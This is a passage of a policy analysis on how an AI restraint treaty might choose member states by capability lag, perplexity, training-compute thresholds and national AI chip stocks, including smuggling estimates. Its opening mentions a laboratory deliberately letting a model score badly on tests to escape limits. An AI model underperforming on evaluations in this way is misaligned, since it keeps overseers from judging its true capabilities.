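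Secrecy could just as easily hide a follower's progress. A government that wanted to avoid the limits could have its laboratory keep a strong model private or let it score badly on the tests. A low public score is therefore weak grounds for leaving a state out, even though a high one is good evidence that somebody built a strong model.

Capability lag is weaker evidence of who built the model. A laboratory can train another country's open-weight model further, or it can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did both for one model in Epoch's data. It trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on outputs from its own R1 and published the result as part of R1's release. Both companies are Chinese, but a laboratory elsewhere could have done the same with the public weights.

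Since any state can download a model about four months behind the leader, drafters would have to limit the test to models that a state's developers trained from scratch. Inspectors could check this from training records. Distillation, which is training on another model's outputs, is harder to rule out because those outputs are only text and may be mixed with a lot of other data.

### If the leader stops

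A capability lag is measured while both the leader and the follower are advancing. A restraint agreement would slow or stop the leader, so a state outside the agreement could then close the gap. Its speed in doing so would depend on how much of its progress comes from its own work rather than the leader's.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Their estimate depends on Chinese progress continuing much as before. This is plausible because the company would keep its chips, staff and data, and would be aiming at a level it knew to be reachable.

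The opposing view is that much of the follower's progress would stop along with the leader's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into two parts in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. One part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because its influence may be large and American companies could act against it.

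How quickly a follower would catch up after the leader stopped depends on how much of the follower's progress would continue, which nobody has measured. Suppose the follower is 8 points behind, as open-weight models were in early 2026, and has been gaining 13.3 points a year. It would close the gap in about seven months if all of that progress continued, in more than fourteen months if half did, and in about two years and five months if a quarter did.

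Ahmed links the possible nine-month lag to a crackdown on distillation, among other causes. If the lag grew after American companies restricted access, that would suggest Chinese developers had relied on that access. But export controls were limiting their supply of chips over the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Both views also tend to conflate catching up with overtaking. Distillation mainly transfers what the stronger model can already do. If the paused companies kept selling access to their existing models, a follower could keep learning from them until it roughly matched them, but would then have to advance on its own. If a large share of a follower's progress is borrowed, that is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that it will pass the frontier than to doubt that it will reach it. Overtaking is the greater danger for an agreement that bans only systems more capable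 than today's.

A pause would also make the lag a poor continuing test of membership. Under Epoch's rule, an outsider that makes no progress falls another month behind every month, even while the leader stands still. Once the outsider comes within a point of the leader, its lag drops to zero. Members would learn more from how many points the outsider is from the prohibited level and how quickly that gap is shrinking.

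### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. Developers split a passage that the model has not seen into N tokens, which are words or parts of words, and record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

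log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss is better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

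Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" defined by perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, but expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The proposal concerns companies, but a treaty could apply the same scale to states by measuring how close each one's best model is to the limit.

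Perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reinforce the attempts that succeed. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out how little OpenAI's perplexity changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Those models are almost three years and about 28 ECI points apart. On perplexity alone, a state whose best model resembled GPT-4 would have appeared nearly level with the leader at the end of 2025.

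Scores are also hard to compare between laboratories. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If one company's method produced 30% more tokens from the same passage, its score would be 23% lower for equally good predictions. That is about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to a score just under 0.8. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this distortion, but it would not stop deliberate manipulation. Ivanov observes that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable.

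Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that companies unable to improve their pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica, summarising the reply, adds that companies could also use the wait to find better training methods and so be ready to advance quickly once the limit rose.

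Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the overall open-weight trend (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly to closed models, especially if a cap pushed companies to concentrate on the later stages of training.

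If it did carry over, the leader would slow down instead of stopping. A frontier that had been gaining 16.6 points a year would gain about 8.6. An outsider 8 points behind that kept gaining 13.3 points a year would draw level in about twenty months, compared with seven if the leader stopped. A looser agreement would therefore give its members more time to bring in the states they had left out.

Perplexity would be easiest to check for states whose developers release their models openly. Outsiders can calculate it for any model whose base version is public, as Ivanov did, and nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. For closed American models, outsiders have to rely on what the company reports or on an inspector with access.

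Even so, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR considers perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that a colleague who posts as Tenobrus is unsure perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on the size of training runs would miss those efficiency gains, while a limit on perplexity would catch the ones that improve pretraining.

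## Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run or model falls under a rule. Unlike perplexity, training compute measures what went into a training run. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already use such thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. In a membership test based on one, a state would count as a frontier state if a developer based there had trained a model above the threshold.

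### Estimating the size of a run

To process one token, a language model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from that token takes about four more, because the computer has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this gives

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

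Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by 6 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

Many newer models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller number gives the correct total of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger number would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

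If a developer does not publish these numbers, analysts can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieved. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak would perform about 10^25 operations in a month.

The last resort is to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the error put the model above the EU's threshold.

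### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risks", and their developers have had additional duties since August 2025. The European Commission can update this threshold through a delegated act, without the full approval of the European Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out.

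American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it for reporting requirements, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law later that year, uses the same threshold and counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer does after the original training run.

These laws mainly require developers who cross the threshold to test, document and report, whereas a restraint agreement could ban training above it, as the MIRI draft would above 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a developer planning a run in the monitored range, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, must report its code, data and estimated FLOP. The agreement's technical staff can then ask for the model at set points during training and pause the run if the results alarm them. They can also authorise specialised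 runs, such as medical ones.

Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce dangerous capabilities, and they think setting a threshold too high is worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP) would have exceeded their threshold for a ban, as would DeepSeek-V3.

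Treaty drafters do not agree on a training-compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold range.

### From models to states

A rule about models also needs a rule for assigning each model to a state, and the available datasets use different ones. Suppose a British and a Japanese laboratory trained a model together. Epoch AI's country count would class it as multinational and credit neither state. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which draws on Epoch's data, would count it as one model for each state. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, would assign half of the compute to each state. All three use the developers' nationality or affiliation and ignore where the chips were, although the government there may be the only one able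 to stop a training run.

Many states pass a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. By September 2025, American developers had produced over half of the known models above it and Chinese developers a quarter. The EU had 45 such models and the UK 42. In September 2026, Our World in Data listed 19 countries and Hong Kong as having produced at least one, including Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. India was not on the list, though the underlying data may miss secretive developers. A training run of this size costs only hundreds of thousands of dollars, so passing the threshold does not show that a state is near the frontier.

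Epoch's published summaries use thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP but not 10^24, the threshold that matters most for the MIRI draft. The formula can partly fill this gap. Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. LG's EXAONE 3.5 32B was trained on 6.5 trillion tokens and PLaMo-100B, from Japan's Preferred Networks group, on 2 trillion. Both come to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The UAE, South Korea and Japan therefore all meet a 10^24 FLOP threshold with models from 2023 and 2024, although nobody has established how far their current capabilities lag behind the frontier.

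In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Based on where their developers are headquartered, 26 are American, four are Chinese (one from ByteDance, one from Huawei and two generations of Zhipu's GLM-4), two are French and one is Saudi. Six of the American models are Google's, so the UK would also meet the threshold if the work of London-based Google DeepMind counted as British.

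Only two models on the list exceed 10^26, and both are American. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but that estimate is speculative.

| Line (FLOP) | Where it appears | States with a model above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | MIRI draft, ban on further training of existing models | 19 countries and Hong Kong; India not listed (September 2026) |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft, ban on training | At least the US, China, France, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, South Korea and Japan |
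| 10^25 | EU AI Act | US, China, France and Saudi Arabia; the UK if Google DeepMind is British (mid-2025) |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | US (mid-2025) |

Saudi Arabia qualifies at the 10^25 FLOP threshold because of a single model, Aramco's Metabrain, which was trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is only 10% above the threshold, and even Epoch AI's most confident estimates may be off by a factor of three. France's position is only slightly more secure, with an imprecise estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2.

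The Saudi case also shows that training compute is only loosely related to capability. Training Metabrain took more than three times as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3, but only DeepSeek-V3 came near the state of the art. If DeepSeek-V3 had been China's only model, China would have failed a 10^25 FLOP test that Saudi Arabia passed.

The top of the table is probably out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) expected 24 by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 12 to 38. Neither forecast breaks its count down by country, so it is unclear whether any of the models would be Chinese. A test at 10^26 would be useless if it left China out. Poleg's chart, which runs to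 August 2026, shows that the United States and China have nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models, so a third state is unlikely to have trained a model with far more compute than the table shows without anyone noticing.

Drafters could set the threshold as a share of the compute used in the largest training run so far, rather than as a fixed number. Epoch's forecast treats a model as near the frontier if it used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In mid-2025, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest Chinese model on Epoch's list, GLM-4-Plus, used an estimated 3.6 × 10^25, so the United States would have been the only frontier state. One very large run by an American company would have been enough to exclude China.

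### How a fixed line ages

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability, which is at the low end of the range of estimates. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 3 × 10^21 in two years, which is below even the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold.

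The largest training runs have meanwhile grown. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with about two dozen at the end of 2024. A state that first passed that threshold in 2028 could be much further from the frontier than France was when Mistral passed it.

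These two trends call for opposite corrections. Drafters who wanted to pick out the few states at the frontier would have to keep raising the threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes thresholds as numbers meant to rise so that they affect only a small group of systems. Barnett argues that a threshold for prohibited training has to fall as algorithms improve, because otherwise developers could train dangerous models while staying under it. Barnett's approach is the better guide to which states must be members, because any state that can build the restricted systems endangers the agreement, even if the leaders' largest training runs are a hundred times the size of its own.

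Each time the threshold is lowered, it brings in more states, and it cannot be lowered indefinitely. Barnett notes that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett therefore agrees with Scher and colleagues that research should be restricted too, at least if restraint is to last more than a few months. Researchers have to run experiments to develop new algorithms, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that limiting their compute may also slow this work.

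Some critics reject fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable to justify writing a number into law.

### Computation that the count leaves out

The six-times formula describes pretraining. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning can be very long, and the size of the original dataset doesn't indicate how much computation they take. A definition like California's counts this computation, but an outsider estimating the total for a foreign model would need figures that only its developer has.

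Inference, the running of a finished model, is a larger gap. A developer can get more capability from the same training by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. None of the compute-threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews imposes duties on inference. The paper suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training FLOP (California's threshold) in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 (MIRI's threshold) in one that makes heavy use of these methods.

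*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both kinds of compute together, using a weighted sum of their logarithms:

combined score = a × log(training FLOP) + b × log(inference FLOP)

If the two weights a and b were equal, a developer could cut training tenfold and make up for it with ten times as much inference. The paper calls the measure imperfect. It would work better for models than for states, because people in many countries may run the same model and each can choose how much inference to use. Barnett offers some reassurance, since the inference needed to make a model dangerous might itself require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

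Fine-tuning makes it unclear whose training compute should count toward a state's total. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Suppose a company fine-tunes a foreign open-weight model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the rule includes the original run, the company's home state passes a 10^25 threshold even though the company added very little compute. If only the new work counts, the state fails despite having a strong model. Counting only new work suits a membership test better, because including the original run would mostly measure which models companies had downloaded. Epoch's list already takes this approach, counting Llama 3.1-405B once and leaving out the many variants that others have built from it.

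### Missing figures and past runs

Most leading developers no longer publish the information needed to count models above a compute threshold. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, only nine have high-precision estimates. Ten entries are speculative, and eight of those, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate. Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It could not rule out another 22 models, though they are probably below 10^25.

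Where Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, the threshold also relies on the same evidence as capability lag, and is less accurate because the inference adds error. A treaty could require members to report their training runs, as the MIRI draft does, but the states whose status is in doubt are often those that have not joined.

Even exact figures would cover only completed training runs. A government that had just bought ten thousand H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, but until then it would not count as a frontier state. A state that had once met the threshold would still count after its laboratory closed or its staff left, because a cumulative total never falls.

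Governments could also choose whether to cross the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs tens of millions of dollars, so if crossing the threshold earned a seat on a governing body, a rich state could qualify by training a single large, mediocre model. A developer could stop just short of the threshold if crossing it brought only obligations.

### The case for compute

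Belfield argues for thresholds mainly because governments can apply them before training begins. A developer planning a run knows roughly how much computation it will take, so a government can require notice or refuse permission in advance. Regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, and by then it may have caused harm or been stolen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly argues that compute is an objective quantity that allows intervention before uncontrollable capabilities appear.

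Large training runs are also hard to hide because they occupy expensive, conspicuous data centres for months. In 2024 Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. He accepts that the argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to distribute training across many sites.

Lower thresholds make training runs easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of that size needs most of a year to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a developer trying to cross it in secret would have to run a facility visible to satellites for many months. A cluster a tenth as large, which satellites might miss, could reach the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. To catch such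 a run, inspectors would already have to know where the chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become intractable as thresholds fall.

This is a good argument for using thresholds to limit training, but a much weaker one for using them to decide membership. The advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before a run, whereas the membership test counts runs that have already taken place. Drafters could keep that advantage only by asking how large a run each state could carry out next, which depends mainly on its chips.

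## National stocks of AI chips

A state's compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips on its territory, or owned by its companies, at a given time. Unlike a membership test based on past training runs, one based on compute stock includes a state that has just received its first large shipment of chips and excludes one that has sold its chips.

Analysts estimate national stocks from chipmakers' sales, customs records and surveys of data centres. All three methods put the United States far ahead of China, and China ahead of every other country. They give very different figures for China's share and for the rest of the world's.

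### Sales, customs records and surveys

Sales are the best guide to the number of AI chips in the world. Epoch AI estimates them from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of these were running, if chips take three months to go from the factory into service, or 12 million if they take six.

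Sales figures are weak evidence of where a chip ends up. Epoch AI can identify some chips that went to Chinese companies by their type, since Nvidia and AMD designed models such as the H20 to comply with American export rules. But its ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, and a company based in one country may build its data centres in another.

Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records can be used to trace where they go from there. Using these records and estimates of China's own production, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (*Geopolitics of AI*). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.

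Customs data are of limited use because their categories are broad. The US Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the World Trade Organization's list of AI-related products has roughly 100 lines, from raw silicon to high-end servers, and that most trade data mix AI hardware with ordinary computers. A shipment's listed destination may also not be its final one. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, and Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the chips on.

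National stocks of AI chips can be estimated by surveying the facilities that house them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 systems and found 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, with marginal shares in the UK, Germany and Japan. The survey covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues still think the distribution is broadly representative, but the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese data as a lower bound because so little is public.

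China's share is therefore 15% by survey and 10% by customs records. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a companion to a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch's ownership data and puts the share at about 5% in H100-equivalents or 11.5% in gigawatts. The gigawatt share is higher because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between this 5% and the 10% from customs records, since counting smuggled chips would add about three points. If a treaty required the participation of every state with more than a tenth of the world's AI compute, China's inclusion would depend on the method its drafters chose.

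The share held by countries other than the United States and China matters more here, because all the doubtful cases are among them. That share is 18% according to customs records and 10% according to the survey. If the world stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, these countries hold 3.6 million by the first figure and 2 million by the second.

Survey totals are also unreliable as absolute numbers. The Oxford Martin blueprint's capacity figures for October 2025 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7, which is 7% of what chipmakers had sold worldwide by December 2025. The figures may be a fair guide to the relative size of national stocks, but a minimum based on them would be far too low.

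### Territory, ownership and use

"A state's chips" can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the chips its developers can use. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Megaspeed has data centres in Malaysia. If it rented a server there to a Chinese developer, the server's chips would count towards Malaysia's stock by territory, Singapore's by ownership and China's by use.

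Ownership is the most concentrated of the three. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, and the 71% excludes other large American owners such as xAI, now part of SpaceX.

The companies that train the leading models often use chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of use in December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's AI division. If Google DeepMind counted as British, the UK would have one of the world's largest stocks by use, even though Google owns the chips and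 could reassign them.

Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. In March 2025, engineers from China reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the finished models home (Fortune 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal). Current US export rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips outside China, with some restrictions.

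The best starting point for a restraint agreement is the number of chips located in a state's territory. If members told their cloud companies to cut off an outsider, it would lose the computing power it rented abroad but could still use the chips at home. The territorial count is an upper estimate of what a state could use on its own, because foreign companies own many of those chips and may be able to shut them off.

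Even a count of chips by physical location can be temporarily misleading. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong in late 2026, awaiting Beijing's approval for import to the mainland. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so that one decision could add about 600,000 H100-equivalents to the stock that mainland developers can use.

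### From chips to a training run

A stock of chips determines how quickly a state could complete a training run of a given size:

time in seconds = training FLOP / (H100-equivalents × 9.89 × 10^14 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves, and the constant is the H100's peak. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and one of 10^27 in 293 days.

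The same formula gives a minimum chip stock once drafters choose a run size and a deadline. Ninety days is a reasonable deadline, because a state outside the agreement would want to finish the run before the members could react.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 325 |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 3,250 |
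| 10^26 | 29 days | 32,500 |
| 10^27 | 293 days | 325,000 |

A state that trains for longer needs fewer chips. About 80,000 would be enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. A developer that achieved only 20% utilisation would need twice as many chips as the table lists.

Epoch converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but the constant above is for 16-bit arithmetic. The result is therefore somewhat inaccurate for chips whose ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed differs from the H100's.

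At the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a minimum stock is useless for telling states apart, because 325 chips is a small order. One vendor in China's grey market told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time from him, and another described a single order of 2,000. An agreement with a limit that low needs inspections in almost every state.

A training run of 10^27 FLOP is a better size for identifying states near the frontier. Grok-3 used almost half that much compute in early 2025, and the largest runs will have passed 10^27 since if they kept growing at their usual rate. A run of that size implies a minimum stock of 325,000 H100-equivalents.

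This minimum assumes that the state puts every chip into one training run, which companies don't do. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. A state that could use only a quarter of its chips for the run would need 1.3 million. The minimum applies to a government that is determined to break out and already knows how to train the model, while 1.3 million is closer to what a state needs to compete year after year.

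### Who has enough now

The United States has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, if its 72% share applies to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, plus perhaps 660,000 smuggled chips. Both countries would count as frontier states even if the threshold were 1.3 million, though China would do so only if its smuggled chips were included.

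Europe has the next largest stock, but its size is disputed. Europe 2031 assumes a share of about 5%, or around a million H100-equivalents, and expects about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) suggests a much lower figure. It says that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which held about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Europe as a bloc probably passes the 325,000 threshold on either account, although the Indiana comparison gives only an upper bound. Both figures include the UK, and neither shows that any one European country passes alone.

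Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list South Korea, Italy and Australia among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. South Korea may still have many chips at smaller sites, since Korean companies have trained fairly large models somewhere. Japan's role is marginal in the survey by Pilz and colleagues, but a marginal share of 20 million chips could be several hundred thousand.

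The present stocks of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India are harder to estimate, because most of the published numbers for them describe plans. If Europe has about a million H100-equivalents, the customs data imply that all countries outside Europe, the United States and China have around 2.6 million combined. Eight states could meet a threshold of 325,000 with that many chips, but none would if the chips were spread widely.

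Russia is harder still to assess. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports smuggling of American technology to Russia as well as China. This is evidence of Russian demand and a supply route, but not of a stock anywhere near 325,000.

A lower minimum would include some unexpected states. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found servers with about 86,000 Nvidia chips. These alone could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so Malaysia might meet a minimum set at that level because of one foreign company's data centres.

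### Announced data centres

Announcements make the picture look very different. Epoch AI listed the following projects in May 2025, with rough estimates of their power in H100-equivalents:

| State | Project | H100-equivalents | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | 20 million | 2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | DataVolt at Neom, 1.5 GW | 5.1 million | 2031 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, 500 MW | 1.5 million | 2030 |
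| South Korea | 3 GW site in the south-west | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| France | Fluidstack campus, 1 GW | 1.3 million | 2028 |
| India | Reliance at Jamnagar, 1 GW | 1.1 million | 2027 |

Each of these projects would take its host country past 325,000 H100-equivalents, and all but the Indian project would also reach 1.3 million. The UK and Japan would probably pass 325,000 too. Europe 2031 forecasts at least one British site above 500 megawatts by 2031 and mentions Japanese plans in the hundreds of megawatts. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 500 megawatts of similar hardware would be about 450,000.

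The numbers in the table depend heavily on assumptions about chips that do not exist yet. Epoch assumed that the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would hold 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, or 20 million in total, because it expected hardware to be much more efficient by 2030. With OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips, the campus would hold about 4.5 million.

Such lists can give badly wrong totals if used carelessly. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and China with 400,000. The UAE figure is more than chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It is close to the sum of the figures for the Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project on that campus, so the ranking seems to count planned chips as existing ones and to count some of them twice. South Korea ranks fourth with 5.1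 million, which is the planned capacity of its one unbuilt site.

How much of this will get built varies by country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the UAE and the United States as the most competitive places for AI data centres, largely because major projects move fastest there. They estimate that an 18-month delay from war in the Middle East would drop the UAE to fourth. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, finds a substantial gap between governments' intentions and their actions. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed national investment the index tracks.

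A finished data center can't operate without chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) identifies chip production as a binding limit on the build-out, which means many announced projects depend on the same limited supply.

This is a strong reason to leave announced projects out of a restraint agreement's test for frontier states. The projects in the table rely on imported chips, which the members could probably withhold from a state that refused to join. Counting that state's planned projects would give it leverage based on chips it could get only with the members' help.

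That argument gets weaker as more chips arrive. The first phase of Humain's plan in Saudi Arabia is a cluster of 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which is equivalent to roughly 45,000 H100s and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over two months.

### Smuggled chips

Official figures miss smuggled chips, which matter most for enforcement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

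Epoch made this estimate in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The biggest case concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, which gave a median of 530,000. The detection rate is a guess, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

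The other estimate starts from sellers inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors by the volume each one handles, added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and got a median of 700,000. The overlap between the two estimates is reassuring because they use mostly different evidence, but both have very wide ranges and some cases appear in both.

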